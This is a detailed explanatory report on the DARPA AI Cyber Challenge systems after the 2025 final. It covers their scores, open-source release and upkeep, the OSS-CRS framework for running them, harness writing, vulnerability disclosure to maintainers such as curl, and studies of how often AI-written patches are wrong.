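# The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge systems after the 2025 finals: open-source release and deployment

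## The competition, the systems it produced and their release

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a competition to build software that finds and repairs security flaws in other software without human help. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced it in August 2023 and ran it until August 2025. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), its counterpart in medical research, joined in 2024. Forty-two teams entered, according to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation body that advised the organisers. Seven teams reached the final, and all seven have since published their systems as open source because the rules made publication a condition of the prize money.

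The competition dealt only with open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. Hospitals, banks and utilities depend on it, and volunteers write and maintain much of it. In an earlier DARPA contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, automated systems attacked and defended programs written for the contest. AIxCC used real projects in C and Java, and its teams could use large language models. Potential users of the resulting systems will want to know how well they did, whether the published code runs for anyone except its makers, and whether its fixes end up in software that people use. Good contest results are weak evidence of the last two.

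### From source code to patch

A cyber reasoning system (CRS) takes a program's source code and reports vulnerabilities, each with evidence that it is real and, where possible, a patch. Much of the vocabulary comes from fuzzing, an older technique that all the finalists used in some form. Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs to find those that make it fail.

Suppose the maintainers of a small C library that reads JSON, a common text format for data, want to know whether malformed text can crash it. They write a harness, a short program that accepts a string of bytes and passes it to the library's parsing function. They compile the library with a sanitizer, extra checking code that halts the program when, for instance, it writes past the end of a block of memory. A fuzzer then calls the harness repeatedly, altering earlier inputs and keeping those that reach new parts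 of the code. Eventually, a truncated string may trigger the sanitizer. That string is a proof of vulnerability (PoV), because anyone can feed it to the same harness and reproduce the failure. The AIxCC organisers planted five such memory errors in a single JSON-parsing function of shadowsocks-libev, a network proxy.

Google runs a free service, OSS-Fuzz, that does this continuously for more than 1,000 open-source projects. A project joins by supplying a few standard files, which Chin, in *OSS-CRS*, a talk of May 2026, lists as follows:

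- a Dockerfile, which describes the environment for building the project
- a script, build.sh, which compiles it
- one or more harnesses
- optionally a second script, run_tests.sh, which checks that the program still does its job

This is the OSS-Fuzz format, which AIxCC adopted for the final. The harnesses also determine what counts as an attack, because a flaw that no harness can reach cannot yield a PoV. The organisers left five of their 53 challenges out of the scoring because those projects had no harness.

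Buttercup, built by the New York security company Trail of Bits, illustrates the whole process, which the company describes in *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025). Given a code repository in the OSS-Fuzz format, Buttercup builds the program with and without sanitizers and starts fuzzing, with a language model writing extra inputs. It records every input that causes a crash, a timeout or a sanitizer alarm as a PoV, discards duplicates and sends each distinct crash to the patching component. Meanwhile, conventional analysis tools build a searchable model of the program so that the language models can look up the functions they need. Several AI agents then draft a patch, test it and revise it until the PoV and its duplicates no longer trigger the flaw and the program's other functions still work. Buttercup stores the PoV and the patch for the user, but it does not handle getting the patch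 accepted upstream, in the original project from which other software takes its copies.

The other finalists took the same general approach but built very different systems. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the fullest study of the final, compares the code of all seven finalists. Members of three finalist teams and of the organising company, Kudu Dynamics, helped write it, and the leader of the winning team directed the work, so it is an insiders' account, though they had access to the official competition database. Team Atlanta's Atlantis runs several independent bug-finders side by side and has eight patching agents. BugBuster, from the team 42-b3yond-6ug, relies on traditional fuzzing and program analysis and gives language models a minor role in bug-finding. Theori (2025), by contrast, describes its RoboDuck as having a full pipeline for producing PoVs without fuzzing. Shellphish's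 Artiphishell has 53 components. FuzzingBrain consists largely of 23 separate strategies in standalone scripts, and its team had AI write over 90% of the code.

### The final and its results

The August 2024 semifinal used five well-known projects with 59 planted vulnerabilities. The entrants together found 22 and patched 15. Seven teams won $2 million each and had a year to improve their systems. The final had three unscored practice rounds and one scored round, under AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025).

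In the scored round, the systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits. Of the 48 scored challenges, 16 required a system to search an entire codebase and 32 required it to examine a recent change. A PoV earned up to 2 points, a patch up to 6, and a correct verdict on a report from another analysis tool up to 1. Teams could also earn up to 7 points by bundling findings about the same vulnerability, or lose up to 7 by bundling them wrongly. Slow answers earned less, and a multiplier cut the score of any team that was often wrong.

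On stage, the programme manager announced that the systems had found 54 of 70 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. These figures appear in Carney's slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. The organisers later recounted and put the number planted at 63, according to an editor's note to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The numbers found and patched did not change, so the teams found 86% of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 68%. The figure of 70 still circulates, partly because DARPA repeated it in a podcast that September. The totals combine the results of seven systems, and a vulnerability counts as found if any one of them found it.

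The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA reported 18 of these at the time, 6 in C projects and 12 in Java projects, and 11 patches, all for Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 such flaws.

DARPA gives the average cost "per competition task" as about $152, but Carney defines this figure as the cost of one success, which may be a PoV, a patch, a verdict on a report or a bundle. A single vulnerability can produce several successes, so $152 is not the cost of fixing one. The seven teams spent about $359,000 on computing and language models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted vulnerabilities patched. That overstates what one system would cost, since all seven were working on the same challenges.

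Team Atlanta, drawn from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, came first with 392.8 points and won $4 million. Trail of Bits came second with 219.4 points and won $3 million, and Theori came third with 210.7 and won $1.5 million. The gaps reflect reliability at least as much as skill at finding bugs. Zhang and colleagues note that Trail of Bits and Theori both stopped making progress partway through. They think the most likely cause was a challenge built on the network analyser Wireshark, whose compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk. Lacrosse's system stopped for good when its main scheduling machine ran out of memory, and 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points because of a bug in the code that submitted answers. Theori would have finished second without a penalty for wrong submissions.

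Zhang and colleagues also ran an ordinary fuzzer, with no language model, on the harnesses that could reach planted vulnerabilities. It found 34 of the 63 (30 of the 40 in C, but only 4 of the 23 in Java). Established methods could therefore find around half of the final's planted vulnerabilities under laboratory conditions. However, six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 vulnerabilities that this fuzzer missed.

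### The release rule and the timetable

Before the final, DARPA (2024) stated that to compete and accept prizes, a team had to agree to release its system after the competition under a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, which keeps the generally accepted list of open-source licences. DARPA said the aim was to get the technology to security specialists and software developers faster. The rule as stated did not require teams to maintain their code or make it work outside the competition's cloud infrastructure, which DARPA has since shut down.

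Carney announced a release timetable along with the results on 8 August 2025. Shellphish, Team Atlanta, Theori and Trail of Bits released their code that day, as did the makers of SHERPA, a tool that writes harnesses automatically. The team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain was to follow on 10 August, and 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse on 24 August. The competition infrastructure, challenges, data and telemetry (the systems' logs of their own activity) were due in October, after maintainers had heard about the real vulnerabilities in them.

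The teams kept to this schedule fairly well. *All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain*, the slides by Huang, Sheng and colleagues for the DEF CON security conference, already linked to their full final system, which fits the planned date of 10 August. All seven systems were public by 22 September, according to DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), the podcast episode mentioned above. The last two were at most about four weeks late, if they were late at all.

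The October release is incomplete, as AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* has no entry for the telemetry. The archive now has links to the semifinal and final versions of all seven systems, SHERPA, the interface through which the systems received challenges and submitted answers, the scoring software and a visual guide to the challenge code. Visitors are also invited to use the challenges themselves and a benchmark called CRUMBS. In May 2026 Zhang and colleagues were still waiting for DARPA to release the competition data. Disclosure of the real vulnerabilities was also still under way, which may explain the delay. Until the data are released, outsiders can read the systems' code but cannot retrace what each system did during the final.

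### The seven systems and their upkeep

According to DARPA, all seven systems carry licences approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI). The archive does not name the licences, so anyone who wants to build on a system would need to check its repository first. For example, Trail of Bits' GitHub page lists the current version of Buttercup under the AGPL-3.0, which requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to give its users the source code.

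| Place (points) | Team | System | Licence | Published | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (392.8) | Team Atlanta | Atlantis | OSI-approved | Semifinal and final versions | Uncertain for the original; three bug-finding parts now run in OSS-CRS |
| 2 (219.4) | Trail of Bits | Buttercup | AGPL-3.0 (standalone version) | Semifinal and final versions; standalone version for a laptop | None for the competition versions; standalone version active in February 2026 |
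| 3 (210.7) | Theori | RoboDuck | OSI-approved | Semifinal and final versions; standalone version | None for the final version, read-only since February 2026 |
| 4 (153.7) | All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | FuzzingBrain | OSI-approved | Semifinal and final versions; standalone version | Uncertain |
| 5 (135.9) | Shellphish | Artiphishell | OSI-approved | Semifinal and final versions; guide to running it locally | Uncertain |
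| 6 (105.0) | 42-b3yond-6ug | BugBuster | OSI-approved | Semifinal and final versions | Uncertain |
| 7 (9.6) | Lacrosse | Lacrosse | OSI-approved | Semifinal and final versions | Uncertain |

The teams themselves later produced the standalone versions and the local guide. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed this work in March 2026 in *OSS-CRS*. The paper introduces an open framework of the same name, begun by Team Atlanta, for running and combining these systems on one's own machine. They judged the seven systems "largely unusable outside their original teams", mainly because the code still depended on the competition cloud, which no longer existed.

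Two teams have said whether they will maintain their systems. Trail of Bits does not maintain the versions of Buttercup that competed, but it promised to keep improving the standalone version, whose repository showed an update on 16 February 2026. Theori made its final release read-only on 6 February. Its notes describe the code as an archive that will receive no fixes, and refer anyone who wants to run such a system commercially to the company. FuzzingBrain's GitHub page, *All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain*, offers a packaged version that scans a repository with a single Docker command, but it is less clear whether the team will continue to support it.

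In what appears to be the latest count, Chin's May 2026 talk described the released systems as "largely unmaintained", with two archived, three showing no activity and two active. RoboDuck is presumably one of the archived systems, and Buttercup is probably one of the active ones, since it was updated in February. If so, only one of the other five was still under development nine months after the final. Chin works on OSS-CRS, a project justified partly by the neglect of the original systems, but the notices from Theori and Trail of Bits support the same conclusion. An organisation that adopts one of the competition versions will probably have to maintain it alone.

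## How a released system is made to run on a new project

In March 2026, the OSS-CRS developers described three barriers to running the competition versions: dependence on the defunct competition cloud, duplicated infrastructure, and monolithic design. A team can get around these by reworking its own system for an ordinary computer, as Trail of Bits did with Buttercup. OSS-CRS instead provides a common framework that developers can move parts of any system into. Either way, a project without harnesses must first get some.

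### Why the published code did not run

Atlantis, the winning system, needed more than 20 virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure service and 42 TiB of storage. Its code called Azure directly to add machines as the workload grew, and it sent its findings to the competition's scoring interface. Even a user who rented the same machines would therefore have to rewrite parts of the code.

Each team had also built its own tools for compiling a project and recompiling it with a patch. Atlantis used nested containers (packaged environments that hold a program and everything it needs), Buttercup used a dedicated build service, and Artiphishell used two separate components. The developers of OSS-CRS found that assumptions from the competition machines, such as preinstalled tool versions and fixed folder layouts, often failed on other projects. Someone who wants to try all three systems has to repair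 three build pipelines.

Monolithic design makes it hard to use one part of a system without the rest. A user might well want one team's patcher and another's bug-finder, because the teams were good at different things. Jeff Diecks, who leads OpenSSF's work on AIxCC, said on the OpenSSF podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that one team was among the best at writing patches and another was very good at producing PoVs, though neither strength showed in the scores.

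### The laptop version of Buttercup

Trail of Bits made a version of Buttercup that runs on one machine and keeps language model spending within a single project's budget. The user can set a spending limit. Trail of Bits says this version needs at least 8 processor cores, 16 GB of memory, 100 GB of free disk space, a network connection and an API key (an access code for a paid service) from at least one model provider. It works best on Linux with an x86-64 processor, the usual kind in servers and PCs, and works only partly on ARM64 machines such as recent Macs.

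One command installs Buttercup and prompts for the keys, and another starts all its components on the local machine. A third sends it a sample repository with a planted vulnerability, which Buttercup finds and patches in less than 10 minutes. This is a good test of the installation but little evidence of how Buttercup will do on a mature project. Trail of Bits gives no figures comparing the laptop version with the one that competed.

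If a project is already in the OSS-Fuzz format, this is probably the quickest way for its maintainer to try a finalist's system. The main limitation is that it runs only Buttercup.

### How OSS-CRS runs a system

OSS-CRS handles the jobs that every team had programmed separately, such as compiling the project, limiting resources and testing patches. Each CRS keeps only the part that finds or fixes bugs. In this framework, a single fuzzer or patching agent also counts as a CRS.

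The operator first writes a configuration file, known as a compose file. Chin lists the operator's choices, which include the CRSs to run, the computing power and model budget for each, the models they call and the length of the run. Three commands then do the work. For the small JSON library of the earlier example, they might look like this, following the pattern in OpenSSF's *CRS Registry*:

```
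uv run oss-crs prepare --compose-file my-setup.yaml
uv run oss-crs build-target --compose-file my-setup.yaml --fuzz-proj-path projects/jsonlib
uv run oss-crs run --compose-file my-setup.yaml --fuzz-proj-path projects/jsonlib --target-harness parse_fuzzer
```

The prepare phase builds the containers for the CRS's own tools, which the operator can reuse for the next project because they do not depend on the current one. The build-target phase compiles the library in each way the chosen CRSs require, perhaps once with a sanitizer and once with code that records which lines each input reaches. The run phase starts the CRSs on the named harness. A CRS can also examine only a recent change to the code, an option Chin suggests for projects that test every change automatically.

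In July 2026 the developers moved all container building out of the run phase and added an offline option that stops the tool from fetching code updates, according to OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026). These changes should help organisations whose test machines have no internet connection. Such organisations would also need to run a language model on their own servers, which the framework allows.

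#### Model spending

All requests to language models normally pass through a proxy, a program between the CRSs and the model providers. At the start of a run, OSS-CRS gives each CRS its own key with a budget. The proxy adds up the cost of each key's requests and rejects any more once the budget has run out. It also translates model names. The Atlantis component for several languages requests models such as o4-mini and GPT-4o, both now old, and an operator can map those names to current models without changing the code.

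If an organisation uses its own proxy, enforcement of the OSS-CRS cap depends on what that proxy can do. In May 2026 OpenSSF also described a way to run two CRSs, both based on Anthropic's Claude Code, on a personal subscription. This method passes the login token directly to the CRS and skips the proxy, so the cap presumably does not apply.

#### Sharing findings and testing patches

The CRSs in a run exchange results through OSS-CRS instead of communicating directly. Each puts its fuzzing inputs, PoVs, patches or reports of suspected bugs in its own folder, and OSS-CRS copies them to a shared area where the others can read them. If one CRS crashes, the others carry on with what it has already shared. OSS-CRS names each file after a hash of its contents, so identical files appear only once. Two different inputs that trigger the same bug still count as two, so a person or a tool has to identify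 such duplicates later.

Suppose a fuzzer has shared the truncated string that crashes the JSON library. A patching CRS uses it to analyze the crash and drafts a change to the source code. OSS-CRS applies the change, rebuilds the library and feeds the string to the harness again. If the sanitizer no longer reports an error, OSS-CRS runs the library's own tests. If any step fails, the patching CRS can revise its draft. The test step is unavailable for a project that supplies no tests, and even a patch that passes every check may be wrong.

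By default each rebuild starts from scratch, which is slow for a large project. An operator can have OSS-CRS start from a saved copy of the compiled project instead. OpenSSF warns that this may fail if the project's build commands do not work when run a second time.

### What developers have ported

Team Atlanta began with its own system and at first put each CRS, with all its containers, inside one large container. This made it hard to limit resources, reuse earlier builds and find faults, so the team changed to a flat arrangement in which the host machine manages every container directly.

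The port covered three bug-finding parts of Atlantis. The part for several languages took about three person-days, the C part more than four and the Java part about one. A new patching CRS built on Claude Code took about another day. Most of the work was changing configuration and build steps and replacing calls to the competition's interface, while the main bug-finding methods stayed almost unchanged. The team was porting its own system, so outsiders will probably need longer.

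The Java and multi-language parts lost their concolic execution engines in the move. These engines work out mathematically what input would send a program down a chosen path. The engines had caused compatibility problems on varied projects and contributed only 1.7% of Atlantis's results in the competition. The C part lost its backup fuzzers and the component that divided time among harnesses.

By 20 April 2026 bug-finding components from all the finalists were in the framework, according to OpenSSF. The registry now has 39 entries, 21 of them named after a finalist or its system, as OpenSSF lists them:

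| Finalist's system | Bug-finding entries | Other entries |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 5 | 1 for sorting findings, 1 for filtering fuzzing inputs |
| Artiphishell | 7 | None |
| BugBuster | 2 | None; patcher planned |
| RoboDuck | 1 | 1 for sorting findings |
| FuzzingBrain | 1 | None |
| Buttercup | 1 (generates fuzzing inputs) | None; patcher planned |
| Lacrosse | 1 (generates fuzzing inputs) | None |

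Coverage is therefore uneven. A user who wants Buttercup's patching component, which Trail of Bits built from seven AI agents, still has to run Buttercup itself. Registration is also weak evidence of quality. OpenSSF checks that an entry follows the development guide, but in April the developers still listed a quality baseline as a future step.

OSS-CRS is also, for now, mainly a tool for a single machine. Diecks (2026) wrote in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* on 2 April that a CRS could run locally or on Azure without modification. Less than three weeks later, the developers reported that work on remote deployment had stalled because they were waiting for an Azure account.

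A real bug-finding campaign exposed other gaps. In July, OpenSSF noted that OSS-CRS could not carry knowledge from one project to another, resume a campaign or select targets automatically. These gaps matter more to security researchers, who often look for one kind of bug across many projects, than to maintainers with one project to test. By the end of July, the developers had drafted a way to start a run with the findings of an earlier one.

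### The published trial

To see whether the ported Atlantis could find new bugs, its developers ran it on eight OSS-Fuzz projects in C, C++ and Java. The projects ranged from 3,000 to 1.96 million lines of code. Some had recently joined OSS-Fuzz, and others had been there for years. The developers say they did not pick projects where they expected many bugs. Each project got up to 24 hours on 16 processor cores, with 64 GB of memory and a model budget of $50.

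The trial uncovered 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them of high severity. The eight budgets totaled $400, so model spending was at most $40 per bug. The trial used at most 3,072 core-hours of computing (8 projects × 24 hours × 16 cores), or about 307 per bug. Neither figure includes the time people spent reviewing every patch by hand and reporting the bugs. When the developers published the results, maintainers had fixed three of the bugs, confirmed one, and not yet responded about the other six.

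The count has since changed. In the abstract of an August 2026 conference talk, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) report 7 bugs in 6 projects, only one of them of high severity, but don't explain the change. Maintainers may have rejected some of the six reports that were still pending in March, but this is a guess. If all eight runs still count, the upper limit on model spending rises to about $57 per bug. Team Atlanta's total for OSS-CRS, 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, covers more than this trial.

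Even the lower figure shows that parts of Atlantis can find new bugs on one large workstation, without the competition cloud. The trial is too small to predict what another project would get for the same money. It also does not show whether several CRSs together do better than one, a question the developers left for future work.

### What "integration into OSS-Fuzz" means

The phrase can mean that a system accepts projects in the OSS-Fuzz format, that its makers contribute harnesses to OSS-Fuzz projects, or that Google runs the system inside its service. Only the last would bring the technology to every enrolled project without effort from the projects' maintainers.

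AIxCC used the format for the final and OSS-CRS kept it, which is good evidence that the systems accept it. RoboDuck may be a partial exception. Diecks suggested in the podcast that a system that does not rely on fuzzing might also work on projects with no fuzzing set-up, but Theori built RoboDuck for a contest whose code came from OSS-Fuzz, so this advantage is unproven.

FuzzingBrain's developers have contributed most visibly to harnesses. They checked 586 harnesses that OSS-Fuzz was already running for 70 projects and submitted 53 fixes. By their own count, maintainers verified or merged 45 of these, and 35 are now in the projects' code. There is less evidence about new harnesses, although Diecks said that the maintainers of CUPS, a printing system, had welcomed the team's help in extending theirs. Woeste's *Hack to the Future*, an account of how the competition's real bugs reached maintainers,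 describes some projects that had fixed bugs before the official reports arrived. She thinks AIxCC teams had probably given those projects their harnesses, which then found the same bugs again.

There is no public evidence that Google runs any of the seven systems inside OSS-Fuzz. During the competition, Google (2024) promised to integrate advances into the service as they emerged. Two years later it added CodeMender, an AI patching system from Google DeepMind. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) announced this in July without mentioning AIxCC. CodeMender writes patches for memory-safety bugs that OSS-Fuzz finds in C and C++ projects, and during the beta phase Google engineers review each patch before a maintainer sees it. Enrolled C and C++ projects don't need to change anything to receive these patches. The service does not yet offer them for Java projects, so a Java maintainer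 who wants automatic patches would have to run a CRS or another tool.

### Starting without harnesses

If a project has never used OSS-Fuzz, someone has to write its Dockerfile, build script and at least one harness before OSS-CRS can work on it. The harness needs the most care. If the JSON library expects every string to end with a zero byte and the harness leaves that byte out, the library may read past the end of the string and crash, although no correctly written program would call it that way. In FuzzingBrain's audit, 14 of the 53 faulty harnesses would have produced false alarms of some kind.

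In March 2026 the developers of OSS-CRS considered harness writing outside the framework's scope, but by June they were proposing to add it. In a worked example from OpenSSF, a CRS based on Claude Code writes a new harness for tmux, a terminal program, and packages it with the source code for a fuzzer to use. The example starts from tmux's existing OSS-Fuzz files, so this approach would add to a project's harnesses but would not remove the initial set-up for a newcomer.

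SHERPA, the harness writer released at the final, is another option. *HarnessAgent* (2025) examined it and two similar tools on internal functions in 29 large C projects and reported three problems that made such tools unreliable. Harness quality depended partly on whether the language model had the right context, such as header files and examples of how other code calls the function.

The FuzzingBrain team has published the most detailed account of how to do this at scale. In two weeks from mid-April 2026, they produced 472 harnesses for 58 libraries used in the Chromium browser. They report that each harness took about 30 minutes, compared with one or two days by hand. At the manual rate, the full set would have taken one person roughly two to four working years.

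Their method decides what to test before any code exists. A language model divides a library into 5 to 10 tasks, such as "parse PNG image", and a conventional analysis program gives each task a danger score:

danger = Σ (unsafe operations in function *g* ÷ number of calls from the public entry point to *g*)

A task's score is a sum over all the functions that carry it out. For example, a function with four unsafe memory operations that is two calls below the entry point adds 2. Tasks with very low scores are dropped. For each remaining task, an AI agent writes down the rules for calling the library correctly and cites a line of source code for each rule. Another agent writes the harness from that document and corrects it until it compiles.

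The system then tests the harness by using a debugger to confirm that the fuzzing input reaches the intended function, and by running the harness briefly to check whether the harness itself caused any crash. The language model helps choose the entry point, but the team has an experienced reviewer decide borderline cases, because judging whether an attacker could reach a given function takes knowledge of the project. Maintainers who write harnesses for their own project already have that knowledge.

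## How findings are checked, reported and patched, and what became of them

When a CRS finishes a run, its operator has a folder of PoVs and patches. Getting the fixes into the project then takes several checks by the operator and a good deal of a maintainer's time.

### From a crash to an accepted fix

Suppose a CRS has crashed the small JSON library from the earlier example. The operator first reruns the PoV on the library's current version, preferably more than once. In the final, one flaw planted in systemd, which manages services on most Linux machines, caused a crash only on the second execution. The organisers ran PoVs 100 times by default, but Zhang and colleagues found that systems that tried an input only once had discarded valid PoVs.

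A crash may be the fault of the harness instead of the library, so FuzzingBrain's developers check four things about every crash: that the harness's logic is right, that it calls the library correctly, that it does not artificially cross a security boundary, and that it uses the right entry point. The operator then reads the project's threat model, which describes the attackers and failures the project treats as security problems, because some projects regard a crash on malformed input as an ordinary bug.

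The next step is to merge duplicates. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of vulnerability for a single planted vulnerability. But merging too freely can hide separate bugs. Tools that grouped crashes by function counted the five planted overflows in shadowsocks-libev as one bug, because the overflows differed only by line number. The operator should also look for existing reports, since another researcher or OSS-Fuzz may have found the same flaw.

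Teams normally report bugs privately, so that the project can prepare a fix before attackers learn of them. Team Atlanta used GitHub's security advisories and direct email, according to Chin and colleagues. On the OpenSSF podcast, Diecks said that some projects had found it too aggressive when a team's first contact was a pull request, a code change submitted for the maintainer to merge. Other participants suggested first opening an issue that explains how the team found the bug, with the patch attached for consideration. This advice suits minor bugs better, because a public issue would reveal a serious flaw to attackers.

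The maintainer then has to confirm the bug, judge its severity, review or rewrite the patch, work out which versions the bug affects and publish an advisory. A good PoV and patch speed up the first few steps but help little with the rest.

### What reports cost maintainers

The curl project, whose data-transfer software has perhaps 30 billion installations, has documented this burden in the most detail. It began paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019 and received 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000. For years more than 15% of submissions were real, but from 2025 fewer than 5% were. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, blamed the drop partly on worthless reports written with AI. The project stopped paying on 31 January 2026. It also moved its reporting from the HackerOne platform to GitHub, but *curl security moves again*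 (2026) called that a mistake and announced a return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards.

The reports then improved, but their number and length became a problem. By around the middle of the year curl was receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025, and most were long and detailed. In late October about 10 a day arrived for a time, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October 2026. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) rejects the common advice to ignore anything written with AI, arguing that the reports are now typically accurate, if much too wordy, and that ignoring real vulnerabilities would leave users exposed.

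Since 26 October curl has asked researchers to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub, and only high and critical ones privately. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, describes the change as a survival measure for overloaded maintainers and says that over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. An operator who finds a vulnerability in curl today would therefore usually report it publicly.

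A November delivery to the curl project suggests that maintainers still have much work to do even when reports come with evidence. curl had joined OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service inspired by OSS-Fuzz. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that on 5 November the service sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, with inputs to reproduce them and, in many cases, suggested patches. Anthropic rated one medium and 44 low. According to Stenberg's newsletter of 14 November, the curl team considered five to be confirmed vulnerabilities and almost all the rest plain bugs. OSS Scanner did not come out of AIxCC, but a CRS produces much the same kind of report, and its findings need the same sorting.

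The maintainers of FFmpeg, a widely used set of video tools, criticised Google for reporting valid bugs without patches. They called the result "CVE slop", after the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Chin and colleagues cite the dispute as a reason to build systems that deliver a fix with each finding. Google's CodeMender patches should help with this kind of complaint, but it is unclear whether FFmpeg's maintainers are satisfied.

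Other projects have been flooded with reports, as curl was. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) gives two examples. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same bugs. Messages to OpenSSL's security team rose from about nine a month to roughly 70. Sending patches may answer FFmpeg's objection, but it doesn't reduce duplicate reports, and it gives maintainers more to review.

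### The real bugs from the final

OpenSSF wanted the real bugs from the final verified before they were reported to maintainers, so it engaged the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit that organises security work for open-source projects. OSTIF chose Ada Logics, a company with long experience of fuzzing and disclosure. Ada Logics reproduced all 27 candidate bugs after several rounds of testing, with help from the teams and Kudu Dynamics. Some of the reports to maintainers included a patch written by a CRS.

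Woeste reports that some of the 27 had disappeared because the code changed between the competition and the checks. OSS-Fuzz had already found another, which the project had not yet fixed. Others could be reproduced but did not count as vulnerabilities because they fell outside a project's threat model. The documentation for Apache POI, a Java library for reading Microsoft Office files, includes the warning "Expect any type of Exception when processing documents". An exception is Java's normal way of signalling an error, so POI's developers do not regard a PoV that merely causes one as evidence of a security flaw. Woeste suggests that a CRS could read such documentation and discard these findings itself.

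There are three totals for the final's real bugs:

| Total | Who counted | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | DARPA, August 2025 | Real vulnerabilities announced with the results; 11 patches |
| 25 | Zhang and colleagues | Distinct vulnerabilities in 10 projects; patches for 12 |
| 27 | Ada Logics, for OSTIF | Candidates that its engineers reproduced |

No account explains why these counts differ. DARPA announced its count of 18 within days of the scored round, so later analysis probably raised it. One guess is that the gap between 25 and 27 reflects different ways of merging related crashes. Woeste names only six affected projects (curl, shadowsocks-libev, healthcare-data-harmonization, hertzbeat, little-cms and mongoose), and Apache POI is not among them. The list may leave out projects whose findings did not qualify.

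Woeste also does not say how many of the 27 findings the maintainers accepted or fixed. The figure is good evidence that the systems can find real bugs in unfamiliar code, but it is not a count of vulnerabilities fixed.

### What the teams have found since

After the final, several teams turned their systems on other open-source projects. DARPA and ARPA-H encouraged this with an integration prize, extra money for finalists who applied their systems to real software. The 83 vulnerabilities counted for that prize probably overlap with the teams' own tallies:

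| Team | Found | Confirmed, including fixed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 in 26 projects | 43 | 36 |
| Team Atlanta, with OSS-CRS | 25 in 16 projects | 17 | 9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 12 in or around the Linux kernel, 10 in other software | Not given | Not given |

FuzzingBrain's figures date from February 2026, and Woeste repeated them some months later. They cover 62 bugs, of which 4 were rated critical, 18 high, 32 medium and 3 low, while 5 had no rating. The team reports a false-positive rate below 5%. This rate must be the team's own judgement, since maintainers had confirmed only 69% of the reports.

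The share of bugs fixed varies a lot by project. Apache Avro, a data format common in large data systems, fixed all three of its bugs, while BlueZ, the Linux Bluetooth software, had fixed none of five. CUPS fixed all six, although two of these, judging by their names, were probably in its fuzzing harnesses rather than the printing software. Even after a library is fixed, a program that carries its own copy stays vulnerable until someone updates that copy. This applies to simdutf, a text-conversion library used by the JavaScript platform Node.js, in which FuzzingBrain found a high-severity memory error that the developers fixed in version 7.7.2.

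The bugs Team Atlanta found include some in PHP, the database cache memcached and U-Boot, which starts up many embedded devices. Of its 25 bugs, nine were fixed and another eight were confirmed, with fixes in progress. Severities are available only for the team's smaller trial of OSS-CRS. Woeste gives neither severities nor outcomes for 42-b3yond-6ug's bugs, though Diecks said in February that kernel developers had accepted some of that team's bugs and patches.

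Adding the rows together could count some bugs twice. For example, FuzzingBrain and 42-b3yond-6ug both list OpenLDAP and may have found some of the same bugs there. Fixes are the most reliable part of the record, because anyone can look up a change in a project's public code.

### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

A semantically incorrect patch passes every automatic check and still fails to fix the flaw properly, or breaks something else.

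*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into an array. A wrong number in the compiler left the arguments of some 15-argument calls unpacked. The part of mruby that executes the program then treated an ordinary value as an array and read past the end of a block of memory. The developers corrected the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check, at the point of the crash, that the value was an array. The PoV stopped working, but other routines could still crash in the same way. Worse, if the first argument was an array, mruby treated it as the whole list and silently computed a wrong answer.

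#### The 630-patch review

The often-quoted 20–40% range for such errors comes from Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026). The team tested general-purpose coding tools (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Copilot) with five models, in 10 combinations. Each combination received the code, PoV and crash log for 63 crashes from the AIxCC final, and had up to three attempts at each. Team members reviewed all 630 patches by hand and cross-checked 456 of them.

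Of the patches that passed every automatic check, about 20% were wrong in the best combination and about 40% in the worst. Reviewers found that 145 of all 630 patches (23%) were semantically incorrect. The most common fault, found in 55 cases, was changing the program's normal behaviour. For instance, several agents correctly added a check for a missing value but also made the function return early, skipping later steps. In 38 cases, the patch addressed the symptom but not the cause.

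The best combination correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 crashes, compared with 33 for Claude Code and an older model in the 2025 baseline. Each combination ran only once, so small differences between them mean little.

The review did not test the finalists' own systems. The nearest figures for those are from the final itself. Zhang and colleagues put patch accuracy there at 83.8% for Atlantis and 79.2% for Buttercup, which were among the more accurate systems.

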